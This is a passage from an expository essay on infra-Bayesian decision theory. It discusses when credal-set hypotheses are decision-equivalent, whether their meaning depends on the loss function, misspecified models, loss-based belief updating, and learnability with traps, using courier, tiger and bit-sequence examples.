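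Two laws give every policy the same regret exactly when their worst-case expected losses differ by a constant, which is a slightly weaker condition than equal losses. If $W_{\Lambda'}(\pi)=W_\Lambda(\pi)+c$ for every policy, the minimum also changes by $c$, and the constant cancels when we subtract the minimum to get the regret. Conversely, if all regrets are equal, then $W_{\Lambda'}(\pi)-W_\Lambda(\pi)$ must equal the difference between the two minimums, which doesn't depend on the policy. For example, suppose that whatever anyone does, a meteor destroys everything under one law and a meteor of bliss makes everything wonderful forever under the other. The two laws guarantee very different results, but every policy has zero regret under both.

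Decision-equivalence also still holds after averaging over a prior, because replacing one law with a decision-equivalent one leaves every term of the weighted sum unchanged. If the replacement differs by a constant $c$, every policy's total changes by $c$ times the law's prior probability, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Two laws with the same optimal policy can still lead to different decisions when each is combined with another law in a prior. The conservation group's vague law gives patrols a worst-case expected loss of 16 and doing nothing a loss of 20. Under a gloomier law, on which the tigers certainly die out if nobody patrols, the losses are 16 and 100. Patrols are optimal under both laws. But when the group split its prior evenly between the vague law and the law on which the habitats certainly connect well, doing nothing was optimal, with an average loss of 14. If the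 gloomier law replaces the vague one, doing nothing has an average loss of 54, and patrols are better.

### One goal, several goals, every goal

The shopkeeper's neighbor has promised to stay home and sign for the parcel if it comes tomorrow, and that is the only thing about it that matters to her. Her losses for $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 0, 1 and 0. The customer regrets the order and has to pay on delivery, so his losses are 1, 1 and 0. A friend who cares equally about the shopkeeper and the customer averages their losses. The worst-case expected losses from using the new courier are as follows:

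| Credal set | Shopkeeper (0, 1/2, 1) | Neighbor (0, 1, 0) | Customer (1, 1, 0) | Friend (1/2, 3/4, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| $B$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $C$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

If the neighbor could pick the courier, she would compare these numbers with 0.4, her expected loss from the established one. She would choose the established courier under $A$ or $C$ and the new one under $B$. So the three sets are equivalent for the shopkeeper but not for the neighbor.

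Two hypotheses can therefore be equivalent for one loss function, for every loss function in some family, or for all loss functions. In one natural family, the loss is 0 if the parcel arrives today, 1 if it never arrives, and some number $b$ between 0 and 1 if it arrives tomorrow. The worst case is $b$ under $A$, 1/2 under $B$, and the larger of the two under $C$. So $A$ and $C$ are equivalent for anyone who considers a day's delay at least half as bad as a lost parcel, and $B$ and $C$ are equivalent for anyone who considers it at most half as bad. $A$ and $B$ are equivalent only for someone who, like the shopkeeper, considers it exactly half as bad.

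The friend's column shows that two credal sets can be equivalent for each of two loss functions but not for their average. $A$ and $B$ have the same worst cases for the shopkeeper and the customer, but not for the friend. Under $B$, Murphy hurts the shopkeeper most by losing half the parcels and hurts the customer most by delivering them all today. No single distribution in $B$ does both, so the friend's worst case is better than the average of the other two. $A$ contains only one distribution, so the friend's expected loss is exactly that average.

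This could not happen with two precise distributions, because expected loss is linear. If two distributions give equal expected losses for each of two goals, they also do so for any average of those goals. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this linearity for ordinary agents that learn a model of their environment and then plan with it. It defines two models as value equivalent, relative to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they produce the same updates when the agent revises its estimates of how good each situation is. With more policies and functions, fewer models count as equivalent, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. But an agent that needs only a limited range of functions can check equivalence on a basis, a small set of functions that can be scaled and added to produce the rest. Two credal sets can pass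 such a check without being equivalent for the whole range.

New policies can separate hypotheses, just as new goals can. Suppose the new courier offers insurance that costs 0.1 and fully compensates the shopkeeper for a lost parcel. With insurance, her losses are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. The worst case is 0.6 under $A$ and $C$ but 0.1 under $B$, which is better than the established courier's 0.2. Her goal hasn't changed, but it now matters to her whether $B$ is the right set.

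### Recovering a credal set from its worst cases

If we know a credal set's worst-case expected loss for every continuous loss function, we know the set. To see why, suppose that two credal sets $K$ and $K'$ differ, and that $K$ contains a distribution $p$ that $K'$ lacks. Because $K'$ is closed and convex, we can draw a flat boundary with $p$ on one side and all of $K'$ on the other. With three outcomes the boundary is a straight line on the triangle of distributions, and with more outcomes it is a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart. Its equation has the form

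$$\sum_s p(s)\,L(s)=c$$

and we can read the coefficients $L(s)$ as a loss function. With the signs chosen suitably, the expected loss is above $c$ at $p$ and below $c$ everywhere in $K'$. So $K$ has a higher worst case than $K'$ for this loss function. If $W_K(L)$ is the worst case of $K$ under $L$, it follows that

$$K=\{p:\ \mathbb{E}_p[L]\le W_K(L)\ \text{for every continuous } L\}$$

We can restrict $L$ to values between 0 and 1, because adding a constant to all losses or multiplying them by a positive number changes both sides of the inequality in the same way. The argument extends to infinite histories, where the boundary exists by the Hahn–Banach theorem. A continuous loss function depends very little on the distant future, so if two credal sets differ, some loss function that depends on only finitely many rounds separates them.

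Three worst-case expected losses are enough to recover $B$. If someone loses 1 when the parcel arrives tomorrow, their worst-case expected loss is 0, so no member of the set gives that outcome any probability. If they instead lose 1 when the parcel never arrives, the worst case is 1/2, so the highest probability any member gives that outcome is 1/2. If they lose 1 when the parcel arrives today, the worst case is 1, so some member gives that outcome probability 1. $B$ is the only convex set that fits all three values.

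Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability contains the same correspondence. It uses lower previsions, which assign each gamble a lowest acceptable estimate of its expected payoff. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) explains that every coherent lower prevision corresponds to a nonempty, closed, convex set of distributions. A gamble's lower prevision is its lowest expected payoff over that set, and its upper prevision is the highest.

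An observer who watches only the shopkeeper can't answer all these questions, because the shopkeeper has one loss function and only a few couriers to choose from. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin theory lets us infer a single closed convex set from an agent's choices because it assumes we know the agent's preferences between a vast range of acts. As the insurance example showed, observing enough acts under one goal can tell us as much about the agent's credal set as observing choices under many goals.

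### What the convex hull hides

The worst cases determine a set only if we already know that it is closed and convex. Consider again an urn with red and black balls, and let $r$ be the probability of drawing red. One observer knows that $r$ is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4. Another knows nothing, so for them $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. For any loss function, the expected loss is

$$r\,L(\text{red})+(1-r)\,L(\text{black})$$

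which is a straight line in $r$. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, and both observers allow $r=0$ and $r=1$. They therefore have the same worst case for every loss function, even though the first observer knows something substantial about the urn.

Any closed set and its convex hull also lead to the same decisions, because a mixture's expected loss is an average of its components' expected losses and so can't exceed the largest of them. Requiring hypotheses to be convex therefore doesn't change an infra-Bayesian's decisions. But a convex hypothesis cannot record that the urn is lopsided.

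Other decision rules do distinguish the two observers. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) studies a rule proposed by Isaac Levi. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. The rule rejects all other options, and if several remain, it doesn't choose between them. Levi assumed the set was convex, but Decadt and colleagues don't, and they count this among the strengths of their approach.

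Suppose both observers can bet on red, bet on black, or decline to bet. The loss is 0 for a winning bet, 1 for a losing bet, and 1/2 for declining. Under minimax, both observers decline, because either bet has a worst-case loss of 1. Under E-admissibility, declining is acceptable only if $r$ might be exactly 1/2, since otherwise one of the bets is better. The observer who knows nothing may therefore decline, while the one who knows the urn is lopsided must bet but may choose either color.

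This is a simple case of a general construction in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. To test whether a set contains a distribution $p$, they offer a sure prize and a bet on each outcome, with stakes that make all the options equally good under $p$. Under any other distribution, some outcome is more likely than under $p$, so the bet on it is better than the sure prize. The sure prize is therefore acceptable if and only if $p$ is in the set. This means that any two different sets of distributions, convex or not, lead to different choices in some small decision problem.

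Maximality, another rule for sets of distributions, doesn't reflect such differences either. It rejects an option only if some single alternative is better under every distribution in the set. Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that pairwise comparisons of this kind fail to distinguish some sets that have the same convex hull. If one option is better than another under two distributions, it is also better under every mixture of them, so adding the mixtures to the set doesn't change any comparison.

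Mixing can destroy independence. Suppose two coins have the same unknown bias, so that either each lands heads with probability 0.9 or each lands heads with probability 0.1, and the tosses are independent in both cases. You can watch the first coin before betting on the second. If you always bet on heads, or always on tails, your worst-case chance of winning is 0.1. If you bet on whatever the first coin showed, you win when the coins match, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for either bias. A minimax agent therefore does better if it sees the first coin, even though the first toss gives no information about the second under either distribution.

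Under E-admissibility with just the two distributions, copying the first coin is unacceptable, because for either type one of the fixed bets wins with probability 0.9. Adding the mixtures makes copying acceptable, since under the even mixture it wins with probability 0.82 and a fixed bet with only 0.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider it an advantage of their approach that information about one event doesn't become valuable for decisions about an independent one. This looks less attractive with the coins, because heads on the first toss is good evidence that both coins favor heads, and most people would want to see that toss before betting.

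### Whether equivalent hypotheses are the same hypothesis

Decision-equivalence suggests an argument that infra-Bayesian hypotheses have no identity apart from a loss function:

1. Laws that are decision-equivalent under the agent's loss function lead to the same choices.
2. A hypothesis is nothing more than what it contributes to choices.
3. The choices that count are the agent's own, under its actual loss function and with the policies it actually has.
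4. So laws that are decision-equivalent under the agent's loss function are the same hypothesis for that agent.

We proved the claim about choices above, and it holds whatever other laws the agent has in its prior. The claim that a hypothesis is only its contribution to choices is more controversial. The shopkeeper who has $B$ expects that no parcel will come tomorrow. If one does come, she learns that she was wrong about the courier, regardless of her losses. The next section discusses what makes a law true. Diffractor and Kosoy, who founded the theory, had some sympathy for the claim. One of their aims was a notion of hypothesis that would merge "secretly equivalent" sets, such as a set and its convex hull, so that any two distinct hypotheses would behave differently in some relevant way.

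The argument wrongly claims that only the agent's own loss function counts. Kosoy and Appel define "behave differently" by comparing the worst-case values of every continuous function that assigns histories values between 0 and 1. By this definition, two different credal sets are always different hypotheses, so $A$, $B$ and $C$ are three hypotheses. The definition uses all these loss functions at once, so it doesn't depend on which one the agent has.

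There are good reasons to prefer the wider standard. The shopkeeper may tell her neighbor what she knows about the courier, and the neighbor needs to know whether $B$ or $C$ is the right set. The courier may also start to offer insurance, which could change the shopkeeper's losses. On the other hand, the narrow standard could let an agent with little memory save space by storing only what matters for its goal. The shopkeeper could store $C$, because it takes just one inequality to write down and contains every credal set with the same worst case under her losses. Saving space is a good reason to replace a detailed hypothesis with a cruder one, but it doesn't make the two hypotheses the same.

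A more serious objection is that the argument, if it worked, would also apply to Bayesians. Suppose one Bayesian is sure that the parcel will arrive tomorrow, and another thinks it equally likely to arrive today and to disappear. Both have an expected loss of 1/2 under the shopkeeper's loss function, and both would choose the established courier. If that made their beliefs the same hypothesis, then whether two Bayesian hypotheses are the same would also depend on the loss function. Few people would accept this, since the two Bayesians plainly disagree about what will happen. The recovery result doesn't separate the theories either, because in both, two different hypotheses can be equivalent under one loss function but not under all of them. The objection is right that equivalence under one loss function doesn't by itself distinguish an infra-Bayesian from a Bayesian.

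Two different precise distributions $p$ and $q$ are equivalent only if $\mathbb{E}_p[L]=\mathbb{E}_q[L]$, a linear equation that almost any small change to the losses would break. The two Bayesians, for example, have the same expected loss only if a day's delay is exactly half as bad as a lost parcel. The exceptions are losses that ignore something altogether, such as the color of the courier's van, because then disagreements about the color never matter. But credal sets can be equivalent over a wide range of losses that ignore nothing. $A$ and $C$ have the same worst case whenever a delay is at least half as bad as a lost parcel, because the worst distribution in $C$ is then the one in $A$, and the other distributions in $C$ don't affect the worst case.

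$A$ is also nested inside $C$, so it rules out everything that $C$ does and much more. Two different precise distributions can never be nested, because some outcome is more likely under the first and another is more likely under the second. Two hypotheses can still be equivalent for a Bayesian's goal, but neither is just a vaguer version of the other. An infra-Bayesian can have two hypotheses, one strictly more informative than the other, and treat them as interchangeable for one goal but not for another. For the shopkeeper, the extra information in $A$ changes no policy's score. If a day's delay counted as a loss of only 0.1, the worst case for the new courier would be 0.1 under $A$ and still 1/2 under $C$. She would choose the established courier either way, with an expected loss of 0.04, but the regret of using the new one would be 0.06 under $A$ and 0.46 under $C$.

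This depends on the worst-case rule as well as the use of sets. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018), a review of decision rules, notes that under E-admissibility and maximality, a smaller set of distributions means a smaller set of optimal decisions. If the shopkeeper used E-admissibility with her original losses, she could choose either courier under $C$, because the new one is better if it is certain to deliver today and the established one is better if the new one is certain to deliver tomorrow. Under $A$, she could choose only the established courier. E-admissibility therefore distinguishes $A$ from $C$ with the same loss function that makes them equivalent under minimax.

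## What makes a law true and what makes it useful

A law is true if the actual environment obeys it, meaning that the law allows the distribution each policy produces. This condition does not involve the loss function. The conservation group and the logging company want opposite things, but the same laws about tigers are true for both.

Kosoy told Filan that one can think of a convex set as "some property that you think the world might have". The world has many properties, so many laws can be true at once. If a law is true, so is every looser law, meaning one whose credal sets contain the first law's. If two laws are true, so is the law that requires both. The loosest law, which we can call the empty law, imposes no constraint: it allows every distribution under every policy. It is true in every possible world, so nobody learns anything from being told that it holds.

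The condition applies to each policy separately, which limits what a law can express. Suppose a lamp is either permanently on or permanently off, and the switch beside it is not connected to anything. The law built from these two environments allows the lamp to be on or off whether or not the agent presses the switch. A working switch also obeys this law, because the law allows both "on after pressing" and "off without pressing". The law therefore can't express that the switch has no effect. Diffractor and Kosoy noticed that adding an environment to a set sometimes has no detectable effect, so they took the law, rather than the set of environments, as their basic object. This limit doesn't depend on the loss function.

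A law can also be true or false about things that don't affect the agent's loss. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown credal set over outcomes. An outcome can include more than the reward, but Kosoy defines regret in terms of the lowest expected reward that an option's credal set allows.

### Predicting every other bit

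Suppose an agent predicts the bits of an infinite sequence one at a time and sees each bit after predicting it. The law "every even-position bit is 1", a variant of Kosoy's standard example, allows any bits in the odd positions. The agent's loss is the weighted share of errors among the positions that count toward it, so it lies between 0 and 1.

If only even positions count, the agent can predict 1 at each of them, and its guaranteed loss is 0.

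If the loss counts only odd positions, the law is useless to any deterministic predictor. Murphy looks up the prediction for position 1 and makes the bit the opposite. Position 2 holds a 1, as the law requires. Those two bits determine the prediction for position 3, so Murphy can make the bit there the opposite too, and so on forever. The resulting sequence obeys the law, and the predictor is wrong at every odd position. Every deterministic policy therefore has a worst-case loss of 1, just as it does under the empty law. The two laws are decision-equivalent for this loss function, even though the first fixes half the sequence.

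The argument fails if the agent has a fair coin that Murphy cannot predict. The agent can guarantee an expected loss of 1/2 under either law by tossing the coin at each odd position. But another policy is to toss the coin until a 0 appears at an even position and predict 1 from then on. Under the even-position law, no such 0 appears, and the expected loss is 1/2. Under the empty law, Murphy can put a 0 at position 2 and at every odd position after it, so the agent is wrong at every odd position except perhaps the first. The two laws still have the same best guarantee, but they no longer give every policy the same worst case.

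The law "every bit is 1" is stronger than the even-position law. If errors still count only at even positions, the best guaranteed loss is 0 under both laws, but the same policy can have different regret under each. A policy that predicts each bit will repeat the one before it is always right at even positions if every bit is 1, so its regret is 0 under the stronger law. Under the even-position law, Murphy can make every odd bit 0. The policy is then wrong at every even position, so its regret is 1.

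The agent can ignore the difference between "every bit is 1" and "every even-position bit is 1" unless it has some other reason to copy the previous bit. Suppose it puts half its prior on a third law, that each even-position bit repeats the bit before it. If the other half is on "every bit is 1", copying has a loss of 0 under both laws. If the other half is on "every even-position bit is 1", no policy has a loss of 0 under both, because after a 0 at position 1, the third law requires a 0 at position 2 and the other law requires a 1.

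The stronger law is also easier to falsify. A single 0 at an odd position makes "every bit is 1" false but leaves the even-position law true. If only even positions count, the even-position law still guarantees a loss of 0, so the only benefit of the stronger, riskier law is the freedom to use policies like copying. If all positions count, the stronger law guarantees a loss of 0, while the weaker one guarantees only about 1/2.

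### Ranking true laws

One natural measure of a true law's value is the lowest loss that the agent can guarantee by relying on it:

$$G_L(\Lambda)=\min_\pi\,\max_{\rho\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\rho[L]$$

Some laws can be compared without choosing a loss function. Suppose $\Lambda$ is tighter than $\Lambda'$, meaning that $\Lambda(\pi)$ lies inside $\Lambda'(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$. Murphy then has fewer options under $\Lambda$, so $G_L(\Lambda)\le G_L(\Lambda')$ for every loss function $L$, which means that the tighter of two true laws never gives a worse guarantee.

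The laws "every even-position bit is 1" and "every odd-position bit is 1" can't be compared this way. Both are true in a world where all bits are 1. The first guarantees a loss of 0 if only even positions count, but it guarantees nothing about the loss if only odd positions count. The second does the reverse.

The same is true of any two laws about a sequence that the agent can't influence, as long as neither law contains the other. Since we can recover a credal set from its worst cases, some loss function on the bits has a lower worst case under the first law than under the second. Suppose the agent can either accept that loss or take a fixed loss between the two worst cases. Under the first law it accepts the original loss and has the better guarantee, while under the second it takes the fixed loss. Another loss function reverses the result. So for laws of this kind, one law is at least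 as good as another under every loss function only if it is at least as tight.

An agent with a prior over laws does not have to rank them explicitly. Suppose it puts half its prior on the even-position law and half on the odd-position law, and only even positions count. The odd-position law gives every deterministic policy a worst-case loss of 1, so, like the law about the meteor, it doesn't affect which of those policies the agent chooses, and the agent acts as if it had only the even-position law. If only odd positions counted, the same prior would make it act as if it had only the odd-position law.

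### When every model is wrong

If a Bayesian's prior includes the true environment, only one precise hypothesis is true, so the agent doesn't have to rank true hypotheses. An agent that knows the true hypothesis can calculate the best policy for any loss function. But if every hypothesis is false, the agent needs an approximation, and the best one available can depend on its goal.

Suppose each round produces two independent bits. One is irrelevant to the agent and is 1 with probability 0.9. The agent bets on the other, which is 1 with probability 0.7. The agent has two models, each with a prior probability of 1/2, and both treat the bits as independent:

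| | Chance that irrelevant bit is 1 | Chance that relevant bit is 1 | Divergence from the truth | Errors when betting on relevant bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 30% |
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.34 nats | 70% |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.76 nats | 30% |

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(p/q)$, where $p$ is an outcome's true probability and $q$ is its probability in the model. Its unit is the nat when we use natural logarithms. For model 1, only the relevant bit contributes, and the divergence is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.3)+0.3\ln(0.3/0.7)\approx 0.34$. For model 2, only the irrelevant bit contributes, and the divergence is $0.9\ln 9-0.1\ln 9\approx 1.76$.

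Bayes' rule favors the model with the smaller divergence. In ten typical rounds, the irrelevant bit is 1 nine times and 0 once. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favor of model 1 by nine and the 0 divides them by nine, for a total factor of $9^8$, or about 43 million. The relevant bit is 1 seven times and 0 three times, which reduces the odds by a factor of only about 30. The final odds are roughly 1.5 million to one in favor of model 1. The agent therefore bets that the relevant bit will be 0 and is wrong 70% of the time, compared with 30% if it had used model 2. More data only makes the agent more confident in model 1.

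This is the kind of failure that Kosoy described to Filan, in which bits that the agent can't model spoil its beliefs about bits that it can. It occurs here only because the two models disagree about the irrelevant bit. If both gave that bit a probability of 1/2, observing it wouldn't change the odds between them, and the agent would soon favor the model that is right about the relevant bit. A Bayesian agent could therefore avoid this failure by treating every bit it can't model as a fair coin flip.

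Kosoy answers that the things one doesn't know may not be uniformly distributed. Assuming that the irrelevant bit is a fair coin doesn't hurt an agent that bets only on the relevant bit. But if someone later offers this agent slightly better than even odds that the irrelevant bit is 0, it will accept and lose nine times out of ten.

An ordinary statistical model that is wrong can also be adequate for one prediction task and grossly inadequate for another, as Grünwald (2016) points out in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*. His example is a model with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, where the negative log-likelihood is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. The version of the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence is therefore also the best version for predictions with squared-error loss, even if the errors are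 not really normal. This doesn't carry over to absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median.

For example, suppose 80% of a courier's parcels take one day and 20% take eleven. If the shopkeeper fits a normal distribution to the delivery times, she will predict the mean, three days. Her average squared error will be 16, compared with 20 if she predicts one day. But her average absolute error will be 3.2 days, compared with 2 days for the one-day prediction. A correct model would have given her the best prediction for either kind of error.

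### Putting the loss into the update

If the best wrong model depends on the loss, one could let the loss guide the learning. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, propose replacing the likelihood in Bayes' rule with an exponential of the negative loss:

$$\pi(\theta\mid x)\;\propto\; e^{-w\,\ell(\theta,x)}\,\pi(\theta)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for a distribution over a quantity of interest $\theta$, not for a policy. The loss $\ell(\theta,x)$ measures how badly $\theta$ does on the data $x$, and the positive number $w$ sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood and $w=1$, this is Bayes' rule.

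The exponential form follows mainly from a coherence requirement. Updating on one observation and then another must give the same result as updating on both at once with their losses added. Bissiri and colleagues show that this requirement rules out every other form when combined with a few milder conditions, such as that a constant loss leaves the prior unchanged.

To apply the rule to the two models, we assign each a loss of 1 whenever its bet on the relevant bit is wrong. In ten typical rounds, model 1 is wrong seven times and model 2 three times, so the odds for model 2 grow by a factor of $e^{4w}$. With $w=1$, they become about 55 to one. With $w=0.1$, they are only about 1.5 to one, and the agent needs a hundred rounds to reach 55 to one. The choice of $w$ affects how fast the agent learns but not which model it eventually favors. Bissiri and colleagues describe several ways to set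 $w$, including matching the resulting uncertainty to classical confidence intervals, but do not recommend one over the others.

An agent that bets on the irrelevant bit would use different losses and come to favor model 1. Two agents with the same prior and the same evidence can thus end up with different probabilities because they have different goals, which can't happen under Bayes' rule. Bissiri and colleagues ask what a model's prior probability could mean when the model is known to be false. In their framework, the probability concerns which $\theta$ has the lowest expected loss under the true distribution, a question that has a factual answer once a loss is chosen. The two agents therefore don't contradict each other, since one correctly believes that model 2 gives better bets on the relevant bit and the other correctly believes that model 1 gives better bets on the irrelevant bit.

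A loss can also enter through pessimism, which gives more weight to values of $\theta$ with high losses, not less. Grünwald was commenting on a proposal by Watson and Holmes to start with the ordinary posterior and find the worst distribution near it, much as Murphy would. This multiplies the weight of each $\theta$ by $e^{+\lambda \ell}$. Grünwald accepts this kind of caution about outcomes that are still uncertain, but finds it strange to assume the worst about data one has already seen. He justifies the minus sign in the learning rule on the grounds that a $\theta$ with low losses so far will tend to have low losses on new data.

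### A law about the relevant bit

An infra-Bayesian can adopt a law that constrains only the relevant bit instead of choosing between two false models. Under this law, the relevant bit is 1 with probability 0.7 in every round, whatever happened before, and the irrelevant bit can follow any pattern. The true environment obeys the law. An agent that relies on the law bets on 1 and has a guaranteed expected error rate of 30%, even if no computer could predict the irrelevant bit.

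Bissiri and colleagues do something similar to study how genetic differences affect survival in 918 colon cancer patients, using 15,608 genetic measurements from one chromosome. A full Bayesian model would also have to describe how a patient's underlying risk changes over time, regardless of genes. They instead use a loss function, based on a standard method in survival analysis, that leaves this risk out.

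Under another equally true law, the irrelevant bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and the relevant bit is unconstrained. This law guarantees a 10% error rate to someone who bets on the irrelevant bit, but guarantees nothing to someone who bets on the relevant one.

Suppose a third agent bets, before seeing either bit, on whether the two will match. Neither law alone helps this agent. If it has only the law about the relevant bit, Murphy can set the irrelevant bit so that the bet loses. If it has only the other law, Murphy can do the same with the relevant bit. But if the agent has a law that requires both probabilities, the chance that both bits are 1 must lie between 0.6 and 0.7, and the chance that they match must lie between 0.6 and 0.8. Betting on a match then fails at most 40% of the time. Splitting a prior between the two separate laws would not give this guarantee, because each law gives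 every bet a worst-case loss of 1. The value of a law therefore depends on what else the agent can combine it with, as well as on the loss function.

The agent also has to decide how tight a law to use. If the true chance that the relevant bit is 1 is 0.69, a law that requires exactly 0.7 is false. A law that allows anything from 0.6 to 0.8 is true, but it guarantees only that guessing 1 will be wrong at most 40% of the time. A law that allows anything from 0.4 to 1 is even safer, but it raises that limit to 60%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of tossing a fair coin.

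The agent would do just as well with the slightly false law as with the looser true one, since it would bet on 1 either way and be wrong 31% of the time. Model 2 is badly wrong about the irrelevant bit but leads to the same bet. So a false hypothesis can be as useful as a true one. The advantage of a true law is that the agent can rely on its guarantee without knowing anything more about the environment.

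### Two readings of the thesis

A law has content even without a loss function, so the thesis that infra-Bayesian hypotheses have meaning only relative to a loss function is false if read strongly. A 0 at position 2 refutes the law "every even-position bit is 1" for every observer, including one who doesn't care about even positions. No finite record strictly refutes a law that makes the relevant bit 1 with probability 0.7, but the same is true of any precise hypothesis about a biased coin. People test both kinds of hypothesis by counting bits, which doesn't require a loss function.

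An agent's bet on a bit may explain why it has a law about that bit and not some other law, but the bet doesn't change which environments obey the law. This is also the answer to a defender of the strong reading, who could reply that the agent has the law only because it bets on that bit. Similarly, people print tide tables because sailors care about the depth of the water, but that doesn't stop a table from being wrong about the depth.

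This answer works for laws made of credal sets. To make updating consistent, Kosoy and Appel use more general objects that also contain information about expected utility, and it is less obvious that these objects are simply true or false.

A weaker reading is that one can't rank true laws without a loss function. This is correct, except when one law is a tighter version of another. Kosoy told Filan that if the real world is inside one of the agent's sets, "you will learn this fact and exploit it". The loss function doesn't affect whether the world is inside the set, but it determines whether the agent has anything to exploit.

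One could object that the weaker reading is just a familiar point about information. A farmer and a wheat trader can have the same beliefs about tomorrow's rainfall and wheat price, yet the farmer would pay more to know the rainfall and the trader would pay more to know the price. Bayesians accept that the value of evidence depends on goals without concluding that beliefs do too.

The objection is fair, but for a Bayesian with a realizable prior, it applies only to evidence. Such a Bayesian has one true hypothesis to find, and that hypothesis is equally useful to the farmer and the trader. An infra-Bayesian may have many true laws, and its loss function determines which of them affect its choices.

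## Why learnability depends on the loss function as well as the prior

Learnability means the same for laws as for environments: regret on every member of the class vanishes as the agent becomes more patient. Formally, a class $\mathcal{H}$ of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor $\gamma$, such that

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_\gamma,\Lambda,L_\gamma)=0\quad\text{for every }\Lambda\in\mathcal{H}$$

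The policy can depend on $\gamma$ but not on $\Lambda$, because the agent doesn't know which law holds. Some laws may take much longer to learn than others.

Regret depends on the loss function, so a class of laws is learnable only for a particular loss. If all the laws in a class are decision-equivalent under the agent's loss function, the class is trivially learnable because the laws share their optimal policies. The same class may be unlearnable under a different loss.

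### Traps

Suppose the conservation group has to decide in the first year whether to move the last tigers to a new reserve, and can never undo the decision. In one environment, the tigers thrive if the group moves them and die out if it doesn't. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. The loss is 1 for each year without tigers and 0 for each year with them.

Whatever the group decides, its total loss is 1 in one of the environments, where a group that knew which environment it was in would have a loss of 0. Even if the group tosses a coin and moves the tigers with probability $q$, its regret is $1-q$ in the first environment and $q$ in the second, so it is at least 1/2 in one of them. These numbers don't depend on $\gamma$, so being more patient doesn't help, and the pair of environments is not learnable. Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake like this a trap.

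Now suppose a haulage company makes the decision and cares only about how much fuel it uses. Moving the tigers takes the same amount of fuel in both environments, so the two are decision-equivalent for the company. It can leave the tigers where they are and have a regret of 0 in both. The pair is therefore learnable for the company, even though the company knows no more about tigers than the conservation group does.

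The pair would also be learnable if the group cared about the tigers for only the first 100 years, rather than not at all. The wrong decision would still kill the tigers, but the group's regret would be at most $1-\gamma^{100}$, which is about 0.1 for $\gamma=0.999$ and 0.01 for $\gamma=0.9999$.

All of this applies equally to classical agents, since both hypotheses are ordinary environments and the argument doesn't use credal sets. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to act when the hypotheses contain traps.

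Unlike a classical agent, an infra-Bayesian agent can put both environments into a single law. Any class with only one law is learnable, because the agent can follow the best policy for that law from the start. Combining the environments makes the benchmark easier to meet, but it doesn't make the group any better at saving tigers. The agent is now compared with the best guarantee available to someone who doesn't know which environment is real, rather than with the loss of someone who does.

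### What the prior contributes

No prior can make a class with a trap learnable. But if a countable class is learnable, an agent can learn it using any prior that gives every law a positive weight. For each $\gamma$, the agent follows a policy that minimizes its worst-case expected loss, averaged over the prior, and these policies learn the class.

To see why, start with a family of policies that learns the class. Its average regret under the prior tends to zero, because a finite number of laws carry almost all the weight and no regret on the others can exceed 1. The optimal policy's average regret is at least as low. Since regret is never negative, we also have

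$$\zeta(\Lambda)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda,L)\;\le\;\sum_i\zeta(\Lambda_i)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda_i,L)$$

for each law $\Lambda$ in the class. Dividing by $\zeta(\Lambda)$ gives a limit on the regret for that law alone, and this limit also tends to zero.

Dividing by the weight can make the guarantee very weak. If the average regret is 0.01, the regret on a law with a weight of 0.1 is at most 0.1. For a law with a weight of 0.001, the bound is 10, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 on that law, the agent needs an average regret of 0.0001. The weights therefore affect how patient the agent must be, but not whether it eventually learns.

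A reader asked Kosoy why an agent that can't assign probabilities to environments should assign them to laws. Kosoy replied that although the truth lies outside the agent's precise hypotheses, the agent's class of laws probably contains an informative one that the truth obeys. One could start with a prior that favors simple but complete descriptions of the world, which are too hard to compute with, then replace each description with a manageable law that it obeys and give the law that description's weight.

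Kosoy also described the prior as a way to require low regret on most laws while allowing higher regret on complex ones, which are harder to learn. A single regret bound for all laws usually requires a limit on their complexity. The prior is optional. Kosoy and Appel's papers bound the highest regret over the whole class of laws, and an agent could have a credal set of priors instead of a single one.

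If a law's weight reflects how much regret we are willing to accept on it, the weight isn't purely a degree of belief. The weights are also hard to read as probabilities that the laws are true, because they add up to one even though several laws can be true at once.

Putting positive weight on every hypothesis also doesn't protect an agent in an environment outside the hypothesis class. Suppose an agent loses $c$ whenever it takes action Y, nothing when it takes action X, and a further $d$ whenever it sees a bad observation. Its actions don't affect the observations, but it doesn't know this. The observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a long run of good observations later if the agent takes action Y now. When that run doesn't come, the observations spell out an apology and a bigger promise.

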